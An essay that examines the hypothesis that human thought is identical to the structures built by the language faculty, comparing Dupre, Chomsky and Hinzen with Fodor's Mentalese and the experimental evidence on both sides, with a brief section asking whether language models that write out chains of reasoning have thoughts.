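# Whether Thought Is Made of Language: The Identity Hypothesis and What It Implies for Language Models

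## What the identity hypothesis claims

The identity hypothesis is the claim that human thoughts are the structures produced by the language faculty, the part of the mind that builds sentence structures out of words. If the claim is true, thinking that the shop is shut and mentally forming the structure that means the shop is shut are the same process, with no translation in between. The hypothesis has two main rivals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in Mentalese, an inner language distinct from every natural one. A much older idea is that people think in the language they speak, a Spaniard in Spanish and a Pole in Polish. *Crossing the Rubicon* recounts that Plato described thinking as the soul talking to itself, Kant described it as speaking to ourselves, and the behaviourist John B. Watson equated it with subvocal speech.

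Gabe Dupre's *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?* (2020) states the hypothesis with unusual care and defends it, with qualifications, as the "Identification Hypothesis". Dupre proposes that the human ability to think and the human ability to acquire and use a language both centrally depend on one underlying system, so that to exercise either is to exercise the other. He credits the philosopher Wolfram Hinzen with the most detailed version. He finds Noam Chomsky, whose linguistics the idea relies on, somewhat equivocal about it, though more favourable in recent years. Both "thought" and "language" have special senses here, and many quick objections come from reading one of them in its everyday sense.

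### Which thoughts

*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, who walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it and wants some. Her belief has all three of the marks by which Dupre identifies thoughts. First, its content is a complete proposition, which can be true or false, unlike the bare idea of orange juice. Second, it belongs to Mary as a whole person, not to a part of her such as her eyes or her left hemisphere. Third, she can reason with it alongside thoughts on any subject, which Dupre calls "inferential promiscuity", a term borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Stich. For example, the belief combines with her thirst to send her to the kitchen, and with her memory that the refrigerator was empty last night to lead her to conclude that somebody has been shopping.

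Much else in Mary's head lacks these marks. As she looks for the carton, her visual system turns the pattern of light on her retinas into an estimate of the carton's shape, size and distance. That estimate represents something, and perceptual psychologists commonly model the process as an unconscious inference. But Mary does not draw the inference herself, and she cannot take its intermediate steps and reason from them about her shopping. The identity hypothesis does not cover such states, nor those that steer her hand or keep track of where she is in the house. Dupre thinks it wildly implausible that natural language runs these systems, since animals from arthropods to apes have them too. An ant that finds its way home is therefore no counterexample. (Whether defenders may narrow "thought" still further, to get rid of awkward cases, is a separate dispute.)

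Even among beliefs, the hypothesis has to be restricted. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few have ever considered the matter, and it would be odd to suppose that they had all already formed a sentence structure about it. Fodor handled the same problem for Mentalese by restricting his theory to states that affect a person's reasoning or decisions, and a defender of the identity hypothesis can do the same. She can also adopt the usual account of how believing differs from hoping or fearing, in which the same representation plays a different role in the person's mental life.

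### Which language

English, in the ordinary sense, is a public language, a shared, learned system of words and conventions that Chomsky calls an "E-language". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) lays out the classic analysis, by the philosopher David Lewis. On this analysis, a language in the abstract is a function that pairs sentences with meanings. It becomes the language of a population when the members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, which means that they utter a sentence only if they believe what it means, and they believe what they hear. Lewis counts this as a convention because Spanish would serve English speakers equally well if they all switched.

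Most linguists doubt that public languages, as ordinary people count them, are suitable objects of scientific study. Serbo-Croatian stopped counting as a single language almost overnight when the politics changed, though nobody's speech changed much. Some dialects in the Netherlands are closer to dialects across the German border than to those on the Dutch coast, but people still call them Dutch.

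Chomsky's alternative starts with a system inside the head. *Language: UG or Not to Be, That Is the Question* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2015), which he co-authored, describes the language faculty as a computational system, unique to humans, that can generate hierarchical sentence structures of any complexity. This system is distinct from speech and communication. Its central operation, Merge, joins two items into a unit that can then be joined to others, so that "the" and "basket" make a phrase, "in" and that phrase make a larger one, and so on without limit.

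An I-language is a state of one person's language faculty, identified by how it builds structures rather than by which strings it produces. Similarly, one person might multiply by twelve in columns on paper, while another multiplies by ten, doubles the original number and adds the two results. They get the same answers by different procedures. Dupre points out that members of a community could likewise share one public language but have very different I-languages.

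The identity hypothesis concerns I-languages. Dupre does not deny that public languages exist. If they do, he thinks, the word "language" is ambiguous, as "mass" turned out to be after relativity, and the hypothesis is true of I-languages and false of public ones. On this view, the fact that English is public and learned while thoughts are private does not refute the hypothesis.

### From structure to sound

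Between the inner structure and the audible sentence comes externalization, which *The Evolvability of Words* describes as the mapping from the expressions that syntax generates to the systems people use for sound and gesture. Writing is a further form of it. Dupre's example shows what the step can lose:

*She put the keys in the basket on the floor.*

The sentence "She put the keys in the basket on the floor" can have two structures. In one, "in the basket" goes with "the keys", and the keys that were in the basket ended up on the floor. In the other, "on the floor" goes with "the basket", and the keys ended up in the basket. The language faculty builds two different structures, and the ambiguity arises only when externalization turns both into the same string of words. Someone thinking either thought has no doubt about where the keys went, and the identity hypothesis explains this by saying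 that she has formed only one of the structures.

The hypothesis therefore does not claim that people think by talking to themselves. The voice in one's head has sounds and a word order, so on this view it is already partway to speech. Peter Carruthers draws a similar distinction in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), within a related theory on which linguistic structures carry only thoughts that combine information from different domains. He holds that such a thought is non-conscious when its structure has no sound attached, and generally conscious when the mind goes on to produce an imagined sentence from that structure.

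"He stole them from her" can express many different thoughts, depending on who stole what from whom, even though the words and their arrangement stay the same. Dupre therefore identifies each particular thought with a particular occurrence of a structure, in which "he" stands for a certain man, and does not count the repeatable sentence type as a thought.

### What kind of claim this is

Dupre models the identity hypothesis on the identification of lightning with electrical discharge in the atmosphere. Nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of the word "lightning". People recognised lightning for thousands of years without knowing anything about electricity, and it took investigation to show that the flash and the discharge were the same event. Likewise, a person may fully understand the word "thought" without knowing whether thought involves syntax. The identity hypothesis is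 a conjecture about how human minds work, and evidence from psychology and linguistics could show it to be false.

An identity claim is also unusually vulnerable to counterexamples. If thoughts and linguistic structures are the same things, whatever is true of one is true of the other, so a single clear case of a thought that the language faculty cannot build would refute the claim as stated. Its defenders must therefore explain away every apparent case, whereas a claim that the two merely tend to go together could allow a few exceptions.

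The claim also rests on assumptions that Dupre states without arguing for them. These are that thinking works on representations, that representations have parts, that the processes of thought respond to how the parts fit together, and that the representations generally do not depict things as a map or a picture does. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone thinks that the coffee at home has run out, and that if the coffee at home has run out, she ought to buy some after work. She concludes that she ought to buy some after work. The step works because her whole first thought is repeated as part of the second, and her mind responds to that repetition. A picture has no parts of the right kind. One can remove the word "red" from "a red dog" and keep the rest, but in a picture of a red dog the same patch shows both the colour and the dog.

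Fodor accepted all of this but disagreed with the identity hypothesis about which language the representations belong to. Others reject the starting point. Paul Churchland, a connectionist, models the mind as a network of simple linked units with no inner sentences, and Tim van Gelder describes it as a physical system that changes continuously over time. Dupre observes that, on such views, the hypothesis cannot even be stated, since there is no language of thought for natural language to be identical with. The disagreement is not clear-cut, though, because a network of simple units could itself carry structured representations, as Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988.

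### Whorf, Davidson and Dummett

People often confuse the identity hypothesis with the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the claim that the particular language a person speaks shapes how that person thinks. Carruthers reports a typical finding about speakers of Yucatec, a Mayan language that rarely marks plurals and treats many more nouns than English does as names of substances, like "mud". They tend to see objects as similar when they are made of the same material, not when they have the same shape. Even if learning Yucatec does have this effect, it is an effect on how a mind develops. Carruthers is right that it leaves open what the adult thinks in, so a believer in Mentalese could accept the finding. Dupre's version of the identity hypothesis fits poorly with Sapir-Whorf. He supposes that I-languages are largely the same across the species and that the differences between languages lie in vocabulary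 and externalization, a contested proposal within linguistics. If so, speakers of Yucatec and of English have much the same thoughts available to them.

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett made a different claim, that having thoughts depends on having a language. Davidson argued, in Carruthers's summary, that nobody could attribute a finely specified thought to a creature without evidence from its linguistic behaviour, and that such thoughts therefore cannot exist without that behaviour. Dummett allowed animals only "proto-thoughts", images laid over the scene in front of them. Both philosophers were arguing about what thought must be for any creature, and by language they meant public language, used for communication. The identity hypothesis concerns how human beings happen to work. Dependence also differs from identity, since a fire depends on oxygen but is not oxygen.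 Dupre even allows that some animals might think in non-human languages, which Davidson could not have done.

Hardly anyone disputes that thought depends on language in some weaker ways. No one deprived of language would acquire the concept of an electron or of DNA. Writing a sum down relieves the memory, and the philosopher Andy Clark has argued that inner speech may do something similar. Carruthers offers a good way to distinguish a tool for thought from its vehicle, the item that carries a thought's content. If language is only a tool, each thought is a separate event that could have occurred without the sentence, which comes afterwards and makes the next step easier. If language is the vehicle, the thought is not a separate event and could not have occurred without the sentence.

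### Systems that write out their reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a passage of tokens *x*₁ … *x*ₜ, the network turns each into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ). A program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is complete. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of writing receive higher probabilities. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Asked how many eggs are left when someone breaks three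 out of two dozen, a model may write that two dozen is twenty-four and that twenty-four less three is twenty-one before giving its answer. Each step it writes becomes part of the passage from which the network calculates the next token.

If thoughts are linguistic structures, does a language model that reasons in sentences have them? The model writes in a public language, such as English or Chinese, whereas the identity hypothesis concerns structures inside a human mind that come before any string of words. But the model appears to use sentences to get from premises to conclusions, which no one has shown an ant or a pocket calculator to do.

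## The case for identifying thought with the output of the language faculty

Linguists and philosophers built the case for the identity hypothesis on evidence about human beings. It begins with a claim about the main function of the language faculty. In *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language*, Chomsky (2016) argues that the faculty serves meaning first and speech second. Most people assume that language exists for communication, in which case its structures would seem to express thoughts that come from somewhere else. On Chomsky's account, someone who has built a sentence structure can already reason and plan with it, before it is given any sound. It is then hard to see why she should also need a second inner language with the same powers.

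### Merge

Chomsky asks what the simplest operation is that could produce an unlimited number of structured expressions. His answer is Merge, stripped down to forming a set {X, Y} out of two items. It alters neither item and puts them in no order. To build "Dogs chase cats", Merge first joins the verb to its object:

{chase, cats}

It then joins "dogs" to the result:

{dogs, {chase, cats}}

Sets have no order, so {{cats, chase}, dogs} is the same set as {dogs, {chase, cats}}. It differs from {cats, {chase, dogs}}, in which the cats do the chasing. English speakers pronounce the verb before its object and Japanese speakers pronounce it after, but this doesn't change who chases whom.

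Merge can also take a piece of a structure it has already built and join it to the whole. Chomsky's example is {which book, John will read which book}. Both occurrences of "which book" matter to the meaning, which is roughly "for which *x*, *x* a book, John will read the book *x*". But English speakers pronounce only the first, as in "Guess which book John will read", so the listener has to work out where the second belongs. Chomsky takes this as a sign that the language faculty is built more for expressing meaning than for making sentences easy to understand. The example is weaker than he suggests, because dropping the second "which book" saves the speaker effort, as he says himself, and a system that evolved for communication would have to balance the speaker's effort against the listener's.

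Chomsky's better evidence concerns word order. "Birds that fly instinctively swim" is ambiguous, because either the flying or the swimming may be instinctive. "Instinctively, birds that fly swim" can only mean that the swimming is instinctive. "Fly" is the nearer verb if one counts words, but it is embedded in the subject, "birds that fly", so "swim" is nearer in the sentence's structure. Counting words would be the easier rule, yet Chomsky maintains that no language uses it in such cases. He explains this by saying that the system that computes meaning has no access to word order, which externalization adds later because we can only say one word at a time.

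In support, Chomsky cites research that Andrea Moro initiated in Milan. Invented languages with structure-based rules produced normal activity in the brain's language areas, while simpler rules that relied on word order produced diffuse activity, as if people were treating them as a puzzle. This supports his claim about order but fits poorly with the identity hypothesis. Solving a puzzle is a clear case of thinking, and here the brain activity differed from that of processing a language. A defender would have to say that the puzzle-solvers were also using linguistic structures, along with much else.

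Chomsky also conjectures that a small rewiring of the brain, probably within the last 100,000 years, gave one individual Merge. That person could have planned and inferred as no one had before, but speech would have become useful only once descendants shared the ability. Chomsky calls this a reasonable surmise, and it shows how sentence structure could have been useful before anyone spoke.

### How far Chomsky goes

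Chomsky has wavered on whether language and thought are identical, as the remarks that Dupre collects show. In 2007 he wrote that the arguments for an independent language of thought "do not seem to be compelling". In another paper from that year he went further, writing that if the language faculty favours meaning over sound, Merge "provides only a language of thought", together with a basis for externalization. In 2015 he called language "essentially an instrument of thought" but did not go as far as Wilhelm von Humboldt, who he believed had identified the two. Later in the same work he referred to the "language of thought" that everyone's I-language provides. Dupre cites a 2017 paper as developing the 2007 position further.

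Chomsky shows the same hesitation in more technical terms in the 2016 paper. He begins by defining the basic property of language as a procedure that yields endlessly many structures, each with an interpretation at two interfaces. One interface leads to the systems for sound and gesture, and the other to the systems for "reflection, interpretation, inference, planning, and other mental acts". By the end he treats externalization as optional and has dropped the first interface from the definition, but he keeps the second.

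Whether the identity hypothesis is true depends on what happens at that remaining interface. If the systems that infer and plan work directly on the structures Merge builds, those structures are the vehicles of thought and the hypothesis is true. It is false if those systems convert each structure into representations of their own, however well the structures suit them. The argument that meaning comes before sound does not settle which of these happens. It supports only the claim that language is an "instrument of thought", and as the philosopher Colin McGinn points out in *Language As Thought*, one thing can be an instrument of another without being it. McGinn still asserts the identity outright, though he doubts that people think in the language they speak.

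In *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), Eran Asoulin accepts most of Chomsky's premises but not the conclusion. He holds that the mechanisms of language give human thought its unlimited capacity to recombine ideas. But he denies that a natural language is the medium of thought. He also denies that thought requires language, since birds and insects calculate times, durations and positions without it. These calculations don't count against a hypothesis about thought in the narrow sense. Still, his position is coherent, which shows that the identity claim needs a separate argument.

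The dispute over what language is for continues. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use evidence from neuroscience to argue against Chomsky's view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Watumull replied the same year in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*.

### Hinzen's un-Cartesian programme

Wolfram Hinzen defends the full identity claim by denying that there is an interface between language and human thought. In *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?* (2014), he uses "Cartesian" for the view that thought comes first and language expresses it. He finds this view in the seventeenth-century Port-Royal grammarians, and traces of it in Chomsky, who treats syntax as a formal system and leaves reference and truth to systems outside it. Hinzen's "un-Cartesian" thesis is that a single mechanism generates both language and the kind of thought peculiar to humans.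 He does not object to saying that pets think, or that humans sometimes think in images, but he wants to explain why humans think differently from every other species.

Hinzen's argument starts from the limits of concepts without grammar. A person's concept of a dog is a store of general knowledge, which psychologists often model as a network in which "dog" is linked strongly to "bark" and weakly to "feathers". Such associations alone cannot capture the difference between "A collie is a dog", which is true, and "A dog is a collie", which is not. Nor can they capture "This dog has feathers", which might be true of one peculiar dog whatever dogs in general are like. To think that, someone has to pick out a particular animal, which is the role of the subject, and attribute a property to it, which is the role of the predicate. Hinzen concludes that grammar adds reference to concepts rather than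 producing more concepts, and that reference makes it possible to be right or wrong about the world.

Hinzen supports this with a series of sentences that use the same noun. "I ate dog" is about a kind of meat. Replacing "dog" with "dogs", "a dog", "the dog" and finally "this dog" makes the reference increasingly definite, until it is to a particular animal. The concept of a dog stays the same throughout, so he attributes the difference to grammar. He does not attribute it to words like "the" themselves, because Chinese has no word for "the" and its speakers still refer to particular dogs. In "I wished her husband wasn't her husband", the phrase "her husband" picks out a man the first time and describes him the second, though only its grammatical position has changed.

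The examples show convincingly that a network of associations is not enough for propositional thought, but Fodor never thought it was. A separate language of thought could have its own devices for picking things out and describing them, much as formal logic does. Hinzen replies that such a system would only duplicate the distinctions already in grammar. That may be so, but someone who believes in a language of thought would also expect the two to match, because on that view grammar has those distinctions in order to express thoughts that already contain them. The match therefore does not show whether the distinctions came first in grammar or in thought.

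Evidence from creatures without grammar bears on whether reference depends on grammar. Hinzen and Wiltschko (2022), in *Modelling non-specific linguistic variation in cognitive disorders*, report that neither apes nor humans without language use gestures to refer as a child does when she points at a dog just to share the sight of it. Typical children start doing this at about their first birthday, well before they can build a sentence. That looks like reference without grammar, but Hinzen and Wiltschko count the pointing as an early sign of language. They may be right about how children develop, but the thesis becomes hard to test if anything that precedes grammar and resembles it counts as the beginning of grammar.

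Wolfsdorf (2017), in *Hinzen on Grammatical Reference*, raises a related worry that Hinzen's definitions are circular. Hinzen explains this kind of reference as something grammar makes possible, then describes grammar as the system whose most basic function is this kind of reference. Wolfsdorf sees a partial way out, since one can say without presupposing the theory that grammar lets a speaker tie a general concept to a time and place for a listener. But he thinks the idea that reference comes in degrees of strength, as in the series about eating dog, is neither entirely clear nor coherent.

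### Disorders of thought

If language constitutes thought, then a disorder of thought should also be a disorder of language. As Wolfsdorf states the prediction, grammar in particular should explain the linguistic symptoms, and they should not be mere trouble with expression, as he takes them to be in aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

Hinzen's main example is schizophrenia. Some patients hear their own thoughts spoken aloud, or believe that an outside force has put thoughts into their heads. Hinzen connects these symptoms with grammatical person. When Peter is talking, he has to know that *he* is talking, a thought he would express with "I", and not only that Peter is talking, which anyone in the room could know. Hinzen argues that the grammar of "I", "you", "here" and "now" gives people this point of view, and that when it breaks down, they can no longer recognise their thoughts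 as their own. Hinzen and Rosselló (2015), in *The linguistics of schizophrenia*, therefore propose that disorganised language plays a more central part in causing the illness than psychiatrists commonly suppose.

The argument from autism rests on how often language and thought are impaired together. According to Hinzen and Wiltschko, 25 to 30 per cent of school-age children with autism have no functional language, meaning they neither produce nor understand it in any medium. Most of these children are also impaired on tests of non-linguistic cognition. Hinzen and Wiltschko find similar pairings elsewhere, such as the "empty" speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. They argue that nobody would predict this pattern if language merely expressed thoughts that were complete without it. In their model, grammar connects two abilities that partly precede it: sorting what one perceives into categories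 and interacting with other people. They conclude that there cannot be atypical language without atypical thought, or the reverse.

Their opponents would also expect part of this pattern, because if thoughts come first and speech expresses them, a person with disordered thoughts will say disordered things. Only grammatical errors that disordered content cannot explain would distinguish the two views. Unclear reference is poor evidence of such errors, because a patient who says "he" without making clear who that is may have a grammatical deficit or may have lost track of what the listener knows.

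A shared cause could also damage two separate systems. In autism, the word "most" matters too, because the claim that there is no atypical language without atypical thought has to hold for every child. Hinzen and Wiltschko try to rule out one class of exceptions with evidence that children with supposedly specific language impairments also have problems with working memory, processing speed or hearing. But slow processing is not disordered thought in the narrow sense, and a child who thinks ordinary thoughts slowly would still be an exception.

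In 2017 the journal *Theoretical Linguistics* published Hinzen's *Reference Across Pathologies*, his fullest statement of the argument from disorders, with a set of commentaries that included Wolfsdorf's. In another, the philosopher John Collins discussed whether the generative (Chomskyan) conception of language is Cartesian. That matters because a Chomskyan who is not a Cartesian might accept much of Hinzen's account of thought without giving up the theory of grammar Hinzen criticises.

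### The bed that broke and the bed that made

A more direct argument compares what people can think with what their grammar allows. Dupre develops it from Hinzen's work, using an example from Collins. The asterisk marks a sentence that English speakers reject:

- Anton broke the bed.
- The bed broke.
- Anton made the bed.
- *The bed made.

Verbs assign roles to the phrases that go with them. In "Anton broke the bed", Anton is the agent, who does the breaking, and the bed is the thing affected. "Break" doesn't need an agent, so the bed can move into the subject position, as in "The bed broke". "Make" needs both roles, so in "*The bed made" the bed would have to be both the maker and the thing made. A principle that Chomsky proposed in 1981 rules this out by allowing each phrase only one role.

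Dupre claims that "*The bed made" is ungrammatical and that there is no complete thought for it to express. "The child seems sleeping" is also ungrammatical, but everyone knows what it means. He sees nothing outside language to explain why "make" differs from "break", since making and breaking both require a cause. If people thought in a separate language, he argues, the thought might well be available even though English has no such sentence. The identity hypothesis predicts that both will be missing.

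But it is hard to say which thought is missing. If "*The bed made" would have meant that someone made the bed, the passive "The bed was made" already expresses that without naming the agent. Perhaps the missing thought is closer to "The bed broke", which does not imply that anyone did anything. One can say that the bed broke by itself, but it would be odd to say that the bed was made by itself. Yet we can have this thought too. Dupre describes it in plain English as the thought that something or other caused the bed to become made. Someone who came home to find that a draught had blown the covers flat could think that the bed had ended up made although nobody had made it. Dupre also mentions the possibility that the bed made itself, which is false of beds but which a child reading a fairy tale could easily understand.

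A defender may answer that all these thoughts can be expressed in grammatical sentences, so people can think them. That is true, but a believer in Mentalese also expects people to be able to think them. "*The bed made" would favour the identity hypothesis only if it pointed to a thought that Mentalese should make available but nobody can have. Instead, it is a string of words that listeners do not know how to repair. "The child seems sleeping" has one obvious correction, "The child seems to be sleeping", but "*The bed made" has several, which is enough to explain why it baffles people.

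A constraint on concepts might also explain the contrast. Storms and rust can break a bed, but making one takes an agent. The concept of making may include a maker, in which case we cannot conceive of a making without one, just as we cannot conceive of a purchase without a buyer. In a footnote, Dupre considers a version of this explanation in which the grammar can build "*The bed made" but the concept prevents anyone from interpreting it. He prefers the grammatical explanation because Italian has a particle that seems to appear only with verbs like "break", so grammar evidently marks the distinction. But grammar could mark a distinction that originates in concepts, just as English grammar marks the difference between one thing and several.

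The conceptual explanation has its own difficulty with "destroy". Floods destroy villages without human involvement, but English speakers reject "*The village destroyed". Agency therefore cannot fully explain which verbs behave like "break". This still does not save the argument for identity, because anyone who heard a learner of English say "*The village destroyed in the flood" would know what had happened. The sentence seems to be ruled out by grammar, yet people can still think the thought it expresses.

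### Parsimony

Everyone agrees that human beings have a language faculty. If its structures can do everything a language of thought is meant to do, there is no reason to believe in a second system. Hinzen says that grammar, as a way of combining concepts without limit, "comes for free", and that it may be the only such system for which there is evidence.

This argument shifts the burden of proof to those who believe in Mentalese. They ought to name a role that linguistic structures cannot fill, and saying that thought feels different from talk is not enough. But the argument cannot show that no such role exists. Dupre, who is sympathetic to the hypothesis, observes that parsimony favours the theory with fewer parts only when both theories explain the evidence equally well, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

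The identity hypothesis may also be less parsimonious than it looks. Both sides already accept that people have other systems of representation for perception, navigation and the control of movement. Fodor's followers can say that human reasoning extends one of these older systems, which would make Mentalese the simpler theory and language the recent addition. And if Chomsky's remaining interface connects to systems with their own representations, his account already contains two languages. The argument from parsimony would help the identity hypothesis most if linguistic structures had every property that reasoning requires, and Fodor thought they plainly did not.

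## The case for a separate language of thought

Fodor argued that thinking must take place in something like a language, and that this language could not be one that people speak. On his account, this language, called Mentalese, has words, such as one that means "whale" and one that means "mammal". They combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and how they fit together. A person believes that whales are mammals when a Mentalese sentence with that meaning is in their mind and plays the role of a belief in their reasoning and action. If they also believe that Moby Dick is a whale, they can mechanically derive a sentence that means that Moby Dick is a mammal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits William of Ockham with the first systematic account of such a language, in about 1323. The idea was popular in the late Middle Ages and then largely disappeared until Fodor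 revived it.

Nobody speaks Mentalese or listens to it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to the machine language of a computer or the formal languages of logic. Fodor holds that a person thinks in Mentalese without having to read or interpret it. If she had to interpret it, she would need a further language to do so, and another to interpret that one.

### Productivity and systematicity

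Someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to his daughter's daughter's daughter. Memory and patience limit how far a person can continue the series, but the series itself has no end. Fodor concluded that thought is productive, meaning that a person could in principle have an unlimited number of different thoughts. Because a brain has finite storage, he inferred that it holds a finite set of symbols and combines them using rules that can be applied again to their own results.

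The argument's weak point is the phrase "in principle". Nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so a sceptic can deny that there is any unlimited ability that needs explaining. The usual answer uses Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system's rules allow, and performance, which is what it manages with limited time and memory. It seems fair to say that a child who has learned column addition knows how to add numbers that would take more than a lifetime to write down. But the answer assumes that thinking, like column addition, follows rules of combination, which is what Fodor set out to show.

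Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Their argument doesn't require that people can think infinitely many thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, though she may not be able to think that whales are mammals. This is easy to explain if the first thought consists of three symbols in a certain arrangement, because the second consists of the same symbols rearranged. Inference is also systematic. Someone who can infer that it is cold from the thought that it is cold and wet can also infer that the shop is shut from the thought that the shop is shut and the bus has gone. Both inferences use the same operation, which detaches the first half of an "and" sentence.

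Fodor and Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionists. They accepted that one can build a network that represents both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. But they argued that one can just as well build a network that represents only the first, so the fact that minds are networks would not by itself explain why human minds are never limited in this way. Some critics reply that thought is less systematic than Fodor supposed. Andy Clark argues instead that systematicity follows from how we attribute thoughts. We would hesitate to say that someone understood the idea of John loving Mary if she could not understand the idea of Mary loving John. Clark's account explains why we would hesitate, but it doesn't explain why we never seem to meet such a person.

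Both arguments give good reason to think that thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, but neither shows that those parts belong to a language separate from the one the language faculty builds. Merge also produces unlimited structures from a limited vocabulary, and someone who can build {dogs, {chase, cats}} can build {cats, {chase, dogs}}. Much of the evidence for both arguments comes from the sentences people say and understand, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges. A defender of the identity hypothesis can therefore accept both arguments. To separate Mentalese from natural language, its supporters need either a case of sentence-like thinking without the language faculty or a property that thoughts have and linguistic structures lack.

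### Evidence from experiments

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, look for sentence-like representations in places that seem remote from language. They make little use of productivity and systematicity, partly because maps also have parts whose arrangement matters, and partly because some mental languages may have only limited powers of combination. Instead they list six properties that they expect to occur together:

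- Representations have separate parts, as the phrase "a red dog" does and a picture of a red dog does not.
- The parts are independent of their roles. "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
- Some representations apply a predicate to a subject, and the result is true or false.
- There are symbols for logical operations such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- The mind can use the representations in inference automatically, without help from a natural language.
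- The content can be abstract. A symbol can stand for bottles without specifying a shape or colour.

A mental language need not have all six, and the mind may contain several such languages alongside images and maps.

In one experiment, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman taught adults invented words by example. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers compared people's guesses with those of several computer models. Models that relied on resemblance to earlier examples matched people's guesses poorly. Those that had to build every logical operation from a single built-in one matched them better, and those that started with a full set, including "and", "or", "not" and "if", did better again. The best models also had built-in equivalents of "all" and "some".

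Other evidence comes from vision. Psychologists use the term "object file" for the visual system's record of an object as it moves. People can lose track of an object's colour and still remember its orientation, and they sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another, as if the file stored each feature separately. If an object briefly shows a picture of an apple, people respond faster when the word "apple" later appears on it. Merely associated pairs, such as bread and butter, do not produce this effect. The file therefore seems to record what kind of thing the picture showed, as well as what it looked like.

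Quick, unreflective judgements also seem to be sensitive to logic. "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds" together imply that penguins fly. People take longer to reject a false conclusion like this one when it follows from the premises than when it doesn't, even though experimenters ask them only whether it is believable. In another study, Kurdi and Dunham told participants that a green circle would mean that a stranger called Ibbonif was trustworthy and a purple pentagon would mean that he was malicious. Participants who then saw the pentagon formed a negative attitude to him, which showed up even on a timed test designed to detect attitudes that people do not report. If they had merely associated his name with the words around it, the good word and the bad one should have cancelled out.

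These results make it plausible that sentence-like representations are common in the mind. They are less useful against the identity hypothesis, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also oppose. Object files belong to the visual system, which the hypothesis does not cover. People still lose features separately while repeating syllables aloud, which occupies the inner voice, so object files don't depend on inner speech. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that they don't depend on natural language either, but that doesn't follow if linguistic structures exist before they have any sound, as the identity hypothesis holds. The participants who judged penguins and Ibbonif were adults reading sentences, so their language faculties were certainly active. The paper's evidence from infants and animals is more relevant.

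In a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' paper, Dupre suggests how the identity hypothesis could use their findings. The six properties describe something like predicate logic, which he says resembles a verb phrase ("Anton break the bed") more than a complete sentence. Human sentences have further layers, one of which usually places the event in time relative to the moment of speaking. If only human thoughts have such a layer, that might help explain why no other animal has clearly shown it can remember particular past episodes as people do. Dupre admits that the suggestion rests on "big ifs".

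Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, doubts that human thinking has the properties on the list. He points out that children can count the words in a spoken sentence only if they can read, which is odd if language simply expresses thoughts that already come in separate parts. He also cites a nonverbal sorting task he ran with Lilia Rissman, in which people had to discover that the pictures differed in who was acting and who was acted on. About 40 per cent did not discover this in the time allowed. Those who did were better with new cases that resembled the ones they had seen or that showed a typical agent, whereas an independent role should apply equally to anyone who fills it.

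Neither finding is decisive, because people may think with parts and roles that they cannot pick out when they try. Lupyan also mentions that people find "one or the other but not both" notoriously hard to learn as a rule. That is expected if Mentalese has symbols for "and", "or" and "not" but none for this combination, which would then take a long formula to express. Lupyan's best evidence is that people learn even simple rules better when the features are easy to name. If they reason in Mentalese, it is not obvious why a convenient English word should matter, unless it only helps them remember. He adds that the wudsy experiment tested adults, and that Piantadosi has since argued that people could learn "and" and "or". Lupyan suspects that language helps them do so. None of this favours the identity hypothesis, because linguistic structures need separate parts and stable roles as much as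 Mentalese does.

### Public sentences and private thoughts

A more direct way to show that Mentalese is distinct from natural language is to find a property that only one of them has. Dupre examines four traditional arguments of this form and replies that the features they rely on belong to public language, not I-language.

The simplest argument is that thoughts are private, which is why people need language to share them, whereas anyone in the room can hear a sentence. Dupre replies that other people hear only the result of externalization, and that the structure behind the sound is a state of the speaker's mind, as private as any other.

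This reply works, and it does not depend on controversial linguistics. But Wittgenstein had argued that a private language is impossible, and Fodor answered him at length because he believed that Mentalese was such a language. If I-languages are private too, defenders of the identity hypothesis also need to answer Wittgenstein.

### What sentences leave out

Sentences often don't settle what the speaker means, even though the speaker's thought is definite. "She put the keys in the basket on the floor" leaves open where the keys ended up. "The dictator's behavior was sanctioned by the government" may mean that the government approved of it or punished it. "She loved him, and he her" has no verb in its second half. Fodor argued that thought can be productive and systematic only if the parts of a thought and their arrangement fix its meaning. Since listeners often also need to know the situation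 to understand a sentence, he concluded that thoughts could not be sentences.

On the I-language view, the sentence about the keys corresponds to two structures that sound the same, just as "sanction" is two words with one pronunciation. Dupre reports that most generative linguists treat "and he her" as a complete clause, with a second "loved" that externalization leaves silent. This would explain why a listener has to supply "loved" and cannot supply "hated". Some linguists dispute that account of missing words, but the two-structure analysis of the keys sentence is standard. These examples are evidence against the idea that people think in the strings of a public language, but not against the idea that they think in an I-language.

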